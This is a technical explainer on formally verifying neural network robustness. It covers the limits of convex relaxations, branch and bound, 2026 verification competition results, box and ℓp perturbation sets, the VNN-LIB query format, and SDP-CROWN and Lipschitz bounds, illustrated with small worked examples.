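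These improvements raise the question of whether a sufficiently detailed relaxation would always be exact. Mao and colleagues prove that it would not. They consider the best layer-wise relaxation imaginable, which treats all the neurons in a layer jointly and keeps the smallest convex set containing the layer's possible inputs and outputs. Even this relaxation fails on a small network with two inputs in [−1, 1]. Its first two neurons compute

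u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and its later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). No input gives the midpoint, (1, 1), because whenever both neurons are active their outputs sum to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The network's true minimum is 1, which it reaches at u = (1, 0), for example.

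Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the output is 0. The relaxation handles the later layers without reference to the original input, so it cannot exclude this point, and the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error too, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem either. Suppose a relaxation can link 99% of the network's layers, or any other fixed fraction short of all of them. Mao and colleagues reproduce the same error by adding layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no single constraint can link the first neurons to the final layers. This argument also covers the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which links an affine layer to the ReLU after it. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing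 it is no easier than the original verification problem.

Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier and have formalised their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. They prove that every such relaxation fails on some network. The theorem does not establish how large the error is on networks that people actually train, and the extra layers in the proof serve only to make the relaxation fail.

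They also give two remedies. The first is to rewrite the network so that it computes the same function in a form that is easier to bound. If the true output y always lies between m and n, one can append layers that compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every actual output unchanged. For any y, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m. A relaxation that treats the two ReLUs jointly preserves these limits, so it returns exactly m and n however loose the bounds on earlier layers are. The construction is useless as an algorithm because it requires knowing m and n, which are the numbers the verifier has to compute. But it proves that every function a ReLU network can compute has some version that joint relaxations bound exactly. With triangle relaxations, no such version exists even for the function that returns the larger of two numbers.

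### Splitting on the signs of neurons

The other remedy, which practical verifiers rely on, is to partition the input set. In the example with u₁ and u₂, the reachable values form a bent shape, and the relaxation fills in the bend. If the verifier handles each combination of signs of the two neurons' inputs separately, each piece is convex, and the lowest bound over the pieces is the true minimum, 1.

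Branch and bound turns this into an algorithm. The verifier bounds the whole problem and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, sets aside any with a positive bound and splits the rest again. The certified bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among the cases.

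The table shows this for the two-pixel network over the box, using the linear bounds from backward substitution.

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

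The first split settles the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, but the other case still has a bound of −0.5 at (1, 1), where the second neuron's upper line has its largest error, so the overall bound does not change. Splitting the remaining case on the second neuron removes that error and raises the overall bound to 0.5, which is exact. The proof needs three final cases.

In this example, the verifier can minimise each linear function over the whole box. In general, it gets a tighter bound by also using the condition that defines the case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. β-CROWN, the "β" in α,β-CROWN, builds these conditions into bound propagation, so the verifier can process many cases quickly on a graphics processor (GPU) without calling a linear programming solver for each.

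Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice of signs in a form that general-purpose solvers accept. Each unstable ReLU, with input z in [l, u] and output h, gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a is 0, they force h = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on z and h describe exactly the triangle. The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on the values of a until it has an answer.

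When every case fixes the signs of all its neurons, the network is linear within each case and the bounds are exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete, but n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Most runs need far fewer, because some combinations of signs are impossible and others get a positive bound before all their signs are fixed.

No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. A benchmark in the competition report of Ladner and colleagues illustrates why. It translates 100 logical formulas, each with up to 100 true-or-false variables, into ReLU networks. A network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, which is a standard NP-hard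 problem. Four tools still solved all 100 instances, so worst-case running time is a poor guide to how long a particular problem will take.

Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases that branch and bound must check. Mao and colleagues consider a network that computes the largest of d numbers by comparing them one after another. To get exact bounds, branch and bound needs 2^(d−1) cases with single-neuron relaxations, or 524,288 for d = 20, but only one with their best layer-wise relaxation. Certification requires only a positive bound, not an exact one, so the search can often stop sooner. Relaxing neurons jointly also takes more computation per case, so having fewer cases may not save time.

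The way a network is written affects the cost too. If a neuron's input z is always positive, one can replace its output with

c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

which has the same value. When c lies inside the range of z, this swaps a stable neuron for two unstable ones. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter makes properties harder in this spirit, by destabilising neurons without changing what the network computes.

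### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The main track of the seventh neural network verification competition, held in July 2026, tested these methods on 3,373 time-limited problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no incorrect results. PyRAT decided 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. They originally took from seconds to days per property on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Because these networks have so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

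The competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives only a rough idea of how much the additional techniques in α,β-CROWN contribute, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
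|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 120 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

On the malware classifiers, better slopes were almost always enough. On ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers, SuperSimple produced fewer than half the proofs. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet arose partly because the benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could certify.

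The last row of the table covers networks trained to be easy to certify, but 22 of the 60 problems remained undecided. Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, deliberately chose many difficult cases. In the full runs these problems came from, α,β-CROWN timed out on only about 5% of 60,000 images.

A network's parameter count does not predict well how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allow changes to only a few pixels. It proved 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers are harder to relax because they multiply values together and use functions other than ReLU. On traffic-sign networks with binary weights, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, and no tool proved any property.

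A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool, but this result calls for caution. The benchmark excluded nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

### When a counterexample counts

When tools disagree, the competition needs a rule for deciding which is right. In principle, a counterexample settles the disagreement, because anyone can run the network on it. But computers round numbers, so an input that should lie exactly on the edge of the perturbation set may fall slightly outside it. Earlier competitions accepted such inputs within a fixed tolerance.

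Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem by enlarging the set of allowed inputs. In the two-pixel network, if each pixel can change by up to 1.24995, the smallest margin is 0.0001 and the network is robust. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an attack can use x₁ = 1.25005, where the margin is −0.0001. One tool could then prove the network robust while another presented a counterexample, and both would score as correct.

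Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly, so rounding can't enlarge the perturbation set. The organisers run the network on this input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and overrides proofs by other tools. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result doesn't penalise a competing proof. Some ambiguity remains because the reference computation also rounds numbers.

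### Telling a loose bound from a vulnerable network

When a certificate fails, the quickest check is to look for a counterexample, starting where the failed bound is lowest. The linear bound 0.5 − x₁ reaches its minimum of −0.5 at x₁ = 1. The two-pixel network has a margin of 0.5 at (1, 0), so the bound is one unit too low at that point, and the true minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Starting PGD from such a point can help it avoid flat regions like the one around (−0.5, 0).

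If no attack succeeds, the next step is to tighten the bound. If the bound becomes positive, it proves robustness. If it rises but stays negative, the earlier bound was loose, but the network may still be vulnerable. A bound that stops improving is not very informative, since the first split in the two-pixel network left the bound unchanged and the second closed the whole gap. The bounds for the separate cases are more informative, because the first split had already settled half of the box even though the overall bound stayed at −0.5.

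Branch and bound can also disprove robustness. Once a case fixes the sign of every neuron, the network is linear over the inputs in that case, so the verifier can find their lowest margin exactly. If that margin is negative, the input that produces it is a real counterexample.

In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, a failed certificate was much stronger evidence of a real weakness in a network trained against a relaxation than in one trained on PGD examples. For the digit classifier trained on PGD examples, the triangle relaxation failed to certify 61.59% of images. Based on the exact solver's range, between 26% and 56% of these failures were real errors or vulnerabilities. For the classifier trained against a relaxation, 84% of the failures were real.

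A failed attack is also stronger evidence on some networks than on others. On the digit classifiers trained against a relaxation, for which the exact robust error is known, PGD missed 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points of it. But on the competition's version of SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from PGD, SuperSimple's attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Ordinary training is not designed to hide adversarial examples, so PGD should usually do better.

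Inputs that are still undecided belong in a separate group, because counting them as failures hides whether a network is easy to fool or just hard to verify.

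## What does it mean to let every pixel change independently?

Most of the bounds in the worked examples and benchmarks so far are over boxes. A box is a product of intervals, one per pixel, so it contains every combination of its pixels' allowed values. This independence makes the box the easiest perturbation set to compute with. It also lets the adversary change every pixel by the full amount at once, in whatever pattern does the most harm.

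### Minimising one pixel at a time

Concretisation, the last step of linear bound propagation, minimises a linear function of the pixels, wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ plus a constant. Suppose each pixel can move by up to ε from its value in the nominal input x₀. No condition links the pixels, so the smallest value of the sum is the sum of the smallest values of its terms. A pixel with a positive weight does the most harm by moving down, and a pixel with a negative weight by moving up. Either way, its term falls by ε|wᵢ|. The minimum of wᵀx is therefore

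wᵀx₀ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, prove the same rule for intervals of any length. Each pixel goes to the lower end of its interval if its weight is positive and to the upper end if its weight is negative.

This formula is exact and needs only about one multiplication and one addition per pixel, even though the box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. If the pixels shared a budget, the verifier could not treat them separately.

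Attacks also treat each pixel independently. The fast gradient sign method, a simpler predecessor of PGD, moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is the worst change in the box if the network is linear. When a PGD step leaves the box, the attack returns to it by clipping each pixel to its own interval.

Boxes also suit methods that bound each neuron separately, because a ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, so it maps a box to a box. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) point out in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* that bounding neurons one by one implicitly favours the ℓ∞ norm. If another norm describes a layer's values better, separate bounds are loose, even when the verifier handles the input set exactly.

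When a verifier cuts a pixel's interval in two, each half of the box is also a box, so the same formula works on both. In the two-pixel network over [−1, 1]², the linear bound is −0.5. Halving the second pixel's interval raises the overall bound to about −0.17, and cutting it into quarters raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the network robust without splitting on any neuron. But for a 784-pixel image, halving every interval once would create 2^784 boxes, one for each corner of the original box.

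### What independence adds to the adversary

Brightening every pixel by the same amount b changes wᵀx by b times the sum of the weights. If b can be anything from −ε to ε, the change is at most

ε|w₁ + … + wₙ|.

Over the box, the largest change is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so positive and negative weights no longer cancel.

For example, a linear classifier of four-pixel images might have a margin of 0.5 at the nominal image, with pixel weights 3, −2, 1 and −1. A brightness change that shifts every pixel by the same amount, up to ε = 0.1, can lower the margin by at most 0.1, to 0.4, because the weights add up to 1. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, an adversary can darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two. This lowers the margin by 0.7, to −0.2, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 7.

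The two results agree only when all the non-zero weights have the same sign. If the weights add up to zero, as in a simple edge detector, changing the brightness has no effect, but the box can still have a large one. For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the average effect of the box is √n times that of the brightness change, or 28 times for 784 pixels.

The box permits the most total change at its corners, where all n pixel values have moved by ε and the Euclidean distance from the centre is ε√n. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels, the corners are 2.8 from the centre when ε is 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at the common radius of 8/255 the corners are about 1.74 away. Changing a single value moves the image by at most 0.1 in MNIST or about 0.03 in CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 ball large enough to contain the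 MNIST box would also let an adversary turn seven pixels from black to white, which the box forbids. Conversely, the smallest box that contains an ℓ2 ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's edge.

### The box as a threat and as an enclosure

For the four-pixel classifier, −0.2 is the exact minimum over the box. If an attacker can edit the image file and change each pixel separately by up to 0.1, the classifier is vulnerable and the bound is tight. If the threat is a change in brightness and the verifier encloses it in the box, −0.2 is 0.6 below the true minimum. Because the network is linear, this difference is entirely an enclosure gap.

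For some problems, a box is a natural choice of input set because the inputs are separate measurements. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give the example of a network for adaptive cruise control. The car's own speed ranges from 0 to 50, its speed relative to the car ahead from −50 to 50, and the distance between them from 0 to 150. The property requires the suggested acceleration to stay between −3 and 1. Even here, letting the inputs vary independently allows some odd combinations, such as the car standing still while the car ahead reverses towards it at a speed of 50. An engineer has to decide whether this case belongs to the threat, and if it doesn't, the box is an enclosure that is larger than the threat itself.

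The sentence-classifier benchmark in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues is a clearer case of enclosure. Its designers reworded each sentence at the character, word and sentence level while preserving its meaning, turned each version into a vector of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those vectors. The box also contains vectors that may not correspond to any sentence. The many counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found therefore prove that the classifier misjudges some vectors in the box, but not that a reworded sentence can fool it. Rewordings that the designers did not generate may also fall outside the box.

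### Clipping to valid values

Pixel values have limits, and a box can respect them without losing its product structure. If valid values run from 0 to 1, the interval for a pixel with the nominal value x is

[max(0, x − ε), min(1, x + ε)].

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives a specification for MNIST that requires both that no pixel changes by more than ε and that the result is a valid image.

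Suppose the four pixels in the earlier example start at 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The most harmful change would darken the first pixel, but it is already black. Changes to the other three can still lower the margin by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the minimum margin over the clipped box is 0.1 instead of −0.2, and the image is robust to every valid change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The minimum was negative for the unclipped box only because that box includes images with invalid pixel values. Clipping should matter most for images such as MNIST digits, whose black background pixels can only get brighter.

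Many networks expect pixels that have been shifted and rescaled, often by a different factor for each colour. A box is still a box after this preprocessing, but its radius is rescaled too, and budgets that were equal across colours can become unequal. Liu and colleagues, for instance, scale pixels to the range −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.1 in their results equals 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### Different budgets for different pixels

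If pixel i has its own budget εᵢ, the minimum of the linear function becomes

wᵀx₀ − (ε₁|w₁| + … + εₙ|wₙ|).

The computation is no harder, but the budgets still have to be chosen. Liu and colleagues looked for the certified box with the largest volume. With equal budgets, a simple search over one number is enough. With a separate budget for each pixel, they used gradient steps to adjust all the budgets, enlarging the volume while keeping the certified bounds positive. If the result narrowly failed the check, they shrank every budget 1% at a time until the box passed, so the final certificate is sound even if the box is not the largest possible.

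The table gives their results for fully connected networks with three hidden layers. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For unequal budgets, the average is the geometric mean, the budget that would give an equal-sided box of the same volume.

| Images | Training | Equal budget | Average unequal budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
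| MNIST | On PGD examples | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | On PGD examples | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | On PGD examples | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Volume is a misleading measure in so many dimensions. For one MNIST image, the average budget of the PGD-trained network rose from 0.0568 to 0.1462, which multiplies the volume by about 10³²². But the larger box may not contain the smaller one, because the search can increase the budgets of some pixels while reducing others. An adversary who can change every pixel by 0.0568 may then reach images outside the larger certificate. Unequal budgets are an improvement when the threat is itself uneven, but someone has to describe that threat before running the verifier, because budgets found by the search mainly reflect the network.

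Liu and colleagues use it for that purpose, treating a large budget as a sign that the network depends little on that pixel. In a PGD-trained network that distinguished 1s from 7s, the budgets were small around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has. The pattern of budgets also varied little between images. For an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, the average cosine similarity between two images' budgets was 0.996, where 1 means identical proportions and random budgets would give about 0.75.

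The two-pixel network is some reason for caution about this reading. If the pixels have budgets a and b, the true smallest margin is 2.5 minus the larger of 2a and a + b, and the largest box that is truly robust is a square with both budgets just under 1.25. The linear bound is 2.5 − 2a − b, and the largest box it can certify has a just under 0.625 and b just under 1.25. The second pixel therefore looks twice as robust as the first only because of the relaxation.

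Li and colleagues later gave each pixel separate budgets for upward and downward changes. In their example, a classifier takes a single number between 0 and 1, and its answer switches at 0.5. Around the input 0.3, a symmetric interval can extend only from 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one can extend from 0 to 0.5. The set of allowed inputs is still a box, but the nominal input is no longer at its centre.

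Liu and colleagues also propose rotating the box but leave this to future work. Combinations of pixels would then vary independently, and the minimum of a linear function would still be easy to compute. A rotated box could fit a brightness change closely, with one long side along the direction in which all pixels rise together and short sides in the other directions.

### Boxes over some of the pixels

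Setting a pixel's budget to zero keeps it fixed, so a box can also cover changes to a chosen subset of pixels. The VGG-16 properties in the competition let anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values change, and the values that may change are picked at random in advance. These sets are much easier to handle than an ℓ0 ball, in which the adversary chooses the pixels and the verifier has to cover every choice.

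Restricting a pixel can tighten a bound even when that pixel has no effect on the true worst case. If the first pixel's budget in the two-pixel network stays at 1 and the second's drops from 1 to b, the true smallest margin remains 0.5, because the worst input (1, 0) leaves the second pixel unchanged. The linear bound is 0.5 − b and the IBP bound is 0.5 − 2b, so both are exact when b is zero. Linear bounds certify the network once b is below 0.5, and IBP does once b is below 0.25.

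### Why the box became the default

The box became the usual choice partly because it requires little computation, and a common file format reinforced that choice. Since its second edition, the verification competition has used VNN-LIB, a language for stating the property to check. The network comes in a separate ONNX file. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample by stating limits on the inputs and a wrong output. The verifier proves the property by showing that no input meets all these conditions.

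*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the original version of the format, VNN-LIB 1.0. It has one line for each input, with a lower and an upper limit, and a final line that compares two outputs. The input limits define a box, pixel by pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for a small image. But a program can generate the lines, and every verifier can read them easily.

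Other perturbation sets are harder to express in VNN-LIB. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain that a query may refer only to the network's own variables, such as its inputs and outputs. A brightness change is naturally described with an extra variable, the shift b, so whoever writes the query has to eliminate b by requiring every pixel to change by the same amount as the first. The ℓ1 ball is harder still because the language has no absolute values. Describing it directly with sums takes one inequality for every combination of signs, or 2ⁿ inequalities for n pixels. The ℓ2 ball needs only one inequality, but it contains squares, and Daggitt and colleagues say that solvers that accept non-linear constraints are rare.

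Sources disagree about what version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor, while Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. This may be partly because version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted different variants. Some benchmark designers avoided such constraints by moving them into the network. One group needed to compare a controller's output with a linear function of its input, so they added a connection that copied the input to the output. Another built sines and cosines into the network because the language lacked them.

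The same device can describe a perturbation set exactly. To verify a brightness change, one can place a layer before the classifier that adds a single number b to every pixel of the nominal image, so the box becomes an interval for b. For the ℓ1 ball, one can add an output that uses ReLUs to compute the sum of absolute changes, and require that sum to stay within the budget.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced a version with a formal grammar and support for queries about several networks, several inputs and outputs, and hidden layers. For example, a query can declare two copies of one network and require that their inputs differ by at most ε in each pixel, without fixing either image, so users can ask about robustness everywhere, not just near one nominal input. The standard also defines smaller sub-languages and a way for a verifier to report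 which ones it supports. In the 2026 competition, tools could read most of the version 2.0 benchmarks and fell back on version 1.0 when they met an unfamiliar construct.

A more expressive query language does not by itself make bounds tighter. A verifier can accept a query that describes a brightness change exactly and still minimise its linear function over the surrounding box. For the four-pixel classifier, it would report −0.2, although the true minimum over the set described by the query is 0.4.

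## Why are bounds loose when pixels share one budget?

Under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit, pixels share a single budget, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. This weakens the adversary, so the smallest margin is at least as high as over the box of the same radius. The bounds from fast verifiers often improve little, however, because these verifiers relax each ReLU separately. They therefore allow many neurons to reach their extremes together, which the shared budget rules out. The problem also arises beyond pixels. Chiu and colleagues point out that researchers commonly model changes in an image's meaning as an ℓ2 ball of settings for a generative network.

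### The dual norm

The budget does not make concretisation any harder. Over the ℓp ball of radius r, the smallest value of the linear function wᵀx is

wᵀx₀ − r‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the change. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, so a verifier doesn't have to search the ball, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes. For a box, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights. For an ℓ2 ball, it is the Euclidean length of w. For an ℓ1 ball, it is the largest absolute weight, because the most harmful change puts the whole budget on the most sensitive pixel.

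The linear classifier of four-pixel images, with weights 3, −2, 1 and −1 and a margin of 0.5, shows the difference.

| Set of radius 0.1 | Worst change | Margin lost | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | every pixel by 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| ℓ2 ball | each pixel in proportion to its weight | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| ℓ1 ball | the first pixel alone, by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Clipping to valid pixel values is less simple for an ℓ2 ball than for a box. Suppose again that the first pixel is already black and cannot get darker. In the box, this removes the first pixel's effect on the margin and leaves the other pixels' effects unchanged. In the ℓ2 ball, the first pixel had lowered the margin by 0.23, but the budget it no longer uses goes to the other three, whose combined effect rises from 0.15 to 0.24. The smallest margin is therefore about 0.26. The dual-norm formula still gives 0.11, which is a sound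 bound but no longer exact.

### Where the box comes back

A bound can be loose even if the verifier's last step, minimising a linear function, is exact. The verifier builds that function from lines drawn around each ReLU, and these lines have to hold for every combination of neuron inputs within their intervals. Those combinations form a box, even if the pixels vary within a ball.

Suppose first that the verifier for the two-pixel network uses the unit disc only in the last step. It takes the neurons' intervals, [−2, 2], from the enclosing square, so the linear bound is 0.5 − x₁ as before. The disc also reaches x₁ = 1, so the bound's minimum is still −0.5.

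The verifier can do better by applying the dual-norm formula to each neuron's input too. The weights of x₁ + x₂ and of x₁ − x₂ both have length √2, so both intervals shrink to [−√2, √2] and the upper line becomes z/2 + √2/2. This gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − √2 ≈ 1.09 − x₁,

with a minimum of about 0.09 over the disc. The network now passes, but the bound is still 0.41 below the true minimum of 0.5.

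Every minimisation in this calculation was exact, so all the remaining looseness comes from the lines. Each upper line meets its ReLU only at the two ends of the interval, so both lines are exact at once only at the four corners of the square [−√2, √2]². As the pixels range over the unit disc, the neurons' inputs fill a disc of radius √2. The corners lie outside this disc, at a distance of 2 from its centre.

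The mismatch grows with the number of neurons, n. Because the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the ball's edge, Chiu and colleagues argue that enclosing the ball in the box can multiply the attack's effective radius by √n and loosen the bound by the same factor.

### One new constant per layer

Their method, SDP-CROWN, keeps the slopes of the ordinary linear bound and recalculates its constant term, the offset, so that the bound only has to hold within the ball. In the running example this takes one line of algebra. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

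ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2.

Over the square, |z₁| + |z₂| can reach 2√2, which produces the old offset of √2. Over the disc of radius √2, it cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when both inputs have size 1. The offset falls to 1, and

m ≥ 2.5 − x₁ − 1 = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5,

which is the exact minimum. At the corner (√2, √2) of the square, the new bound would be wrong, because it limits the sum of the two ReLUs to 2.41 when the sum is 2.83. That does no harm, since no input in the disc leads there.

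For the general formula, suppose that the inputs z to a layer of ReLUs lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ, and that the verifier needs a lower bound on cᵀReLU(z). With slopes g, the function gᵀz + h is such a bound if

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where the norms are Euclidean and φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0. The number λ is the one extra parameter per layer. Any positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust it by gradient steps alongside the slopes of α-CROWN and stop whenever it likes. In the running example, h = −λ − 1/(4λ). The best choice, λ = ½, gives the offset of −1 and the exact margin. The choice λ = 1 gives −1.25 and a certified bound of 0.25, which is looser but still correct.

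### Why a ball centred at zero is the easy case

If ẑ = 0, no better offset exists for the given slopes. The proof splits each neuron's input into a size and a sign. Each unit of size changes cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz by cᵢ − gᵢ if the sign is positive and by gᵢ if it is negative. Both signs use the same amount of budget when the ball is centred at zero, so the adversary picks the more harmful one, or leaves the neuron at zero if neither does harm. Let vᵢ be the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. The adversary then minimises a linear function of the sizes, with coefficients vᵢ, under an ℓ2 limit, and the dual norm gives the minimum as −ρ‖v‖₂.

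The ordinary offset, which is the one for a box, is −ρ‖v‖₁. Its ratio to the shared-budget offset, −ρ‖v‖₂, is at most √n, reached when all entries of v are equal. The two offsets are the same when only one neuron has a non-zero entry.

The final bound can improve by less than the offset does. Suppose the margin subtracts the outputs of 100 ReLUs whose inputs fill a unit ball around zero. The outputs sum to at most 10. Ordinary linear bounds allow 55, of which 50 comes from the offset and 5 from the slopes. The new offset is 5, ten times smaller, which brings the total to 10. This total is exact and 5.5 times smaller than the ordinary bound.

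Better intermediate bounds can also explain some of the improvement. Chiu and colleagues work through a three-layer network by hand, where the ordinary method gives a lower bound of −2 and SDP-CROWN gives −√2. But for simplicity they compute the ordinary method's intermediate bounds with IBP. With dual-norm intermediate bounds, the ordinary method also reaches −√2, which is the true minimum.

In deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs a ball containing each layer's possible inputs. It multiplies the radius by each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the running example, the matrix stretches every vector by √2, so the ball is exact. A matrix that scales one direction by 10 and another by 0.1 would turn a ball into a thin ellipse, and the ball around that ellipse would be a hundred times too wide in its narrow direction.

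### Lipschitz bounds

A simpler approach ignores the individual neurons. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If L applies to the margin, changing the input by a distance r lowers the margin by at most Lr. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid L. Once L is known, certifying another image takes one evaluation of the network.

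For the two-pixel network, the first layer and the output weights each contribute a factor of √2, so L = 2 and the bound is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. This crude method is exact here because the two layers' worst directions line up.

The Lipschitz bound does worse when the nominal input moves to (−1, 0). At most one neuron can be active anywhere in the unit disc around this point, and the true smallest margin is 2.09. Ordinary linear bounds give 1.79 because they are computed from the neurons' new intervals. The Lipschitz bound is still 0.5 because L must also be valid where both neurons are active.

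Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a smaller valid L. When a ReLU's input changes, its output changes in the same direction by between 0 and 1 times as much. They wrote this as a quadratic inequality, which turned the search for L into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices whose quadratic forms are never negative. Their method, LipSDP, accounts for how consecutive layers fit together, which a product of norms ignores.

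LipSDP takes a lot of computation because it uses one large matrix constraint to cover the whole network. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split this constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy, which helps most in deep networks. But *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) reports that no existing way of speeding up such methods worked well for networks that are both deep and wide. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP and its variants still scaled much worse than the product of norms.

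### Full semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite programming can also bound the margin directly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced such a relaxation for networks of any depth. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables. The relaxation puts the products of all pairs of variables into one matrix and treats its entries as unknowns. A true matrix of products has rank one, which means a single list of numbers generates all its entries. The relaxation drops this requirement because it is hard to enforce, and keeps only the condition that the matrix is positive semidefinite. An ℓ2 limit is a limit on a sum of squares, so it enters the problem directly, without a box around the ball.

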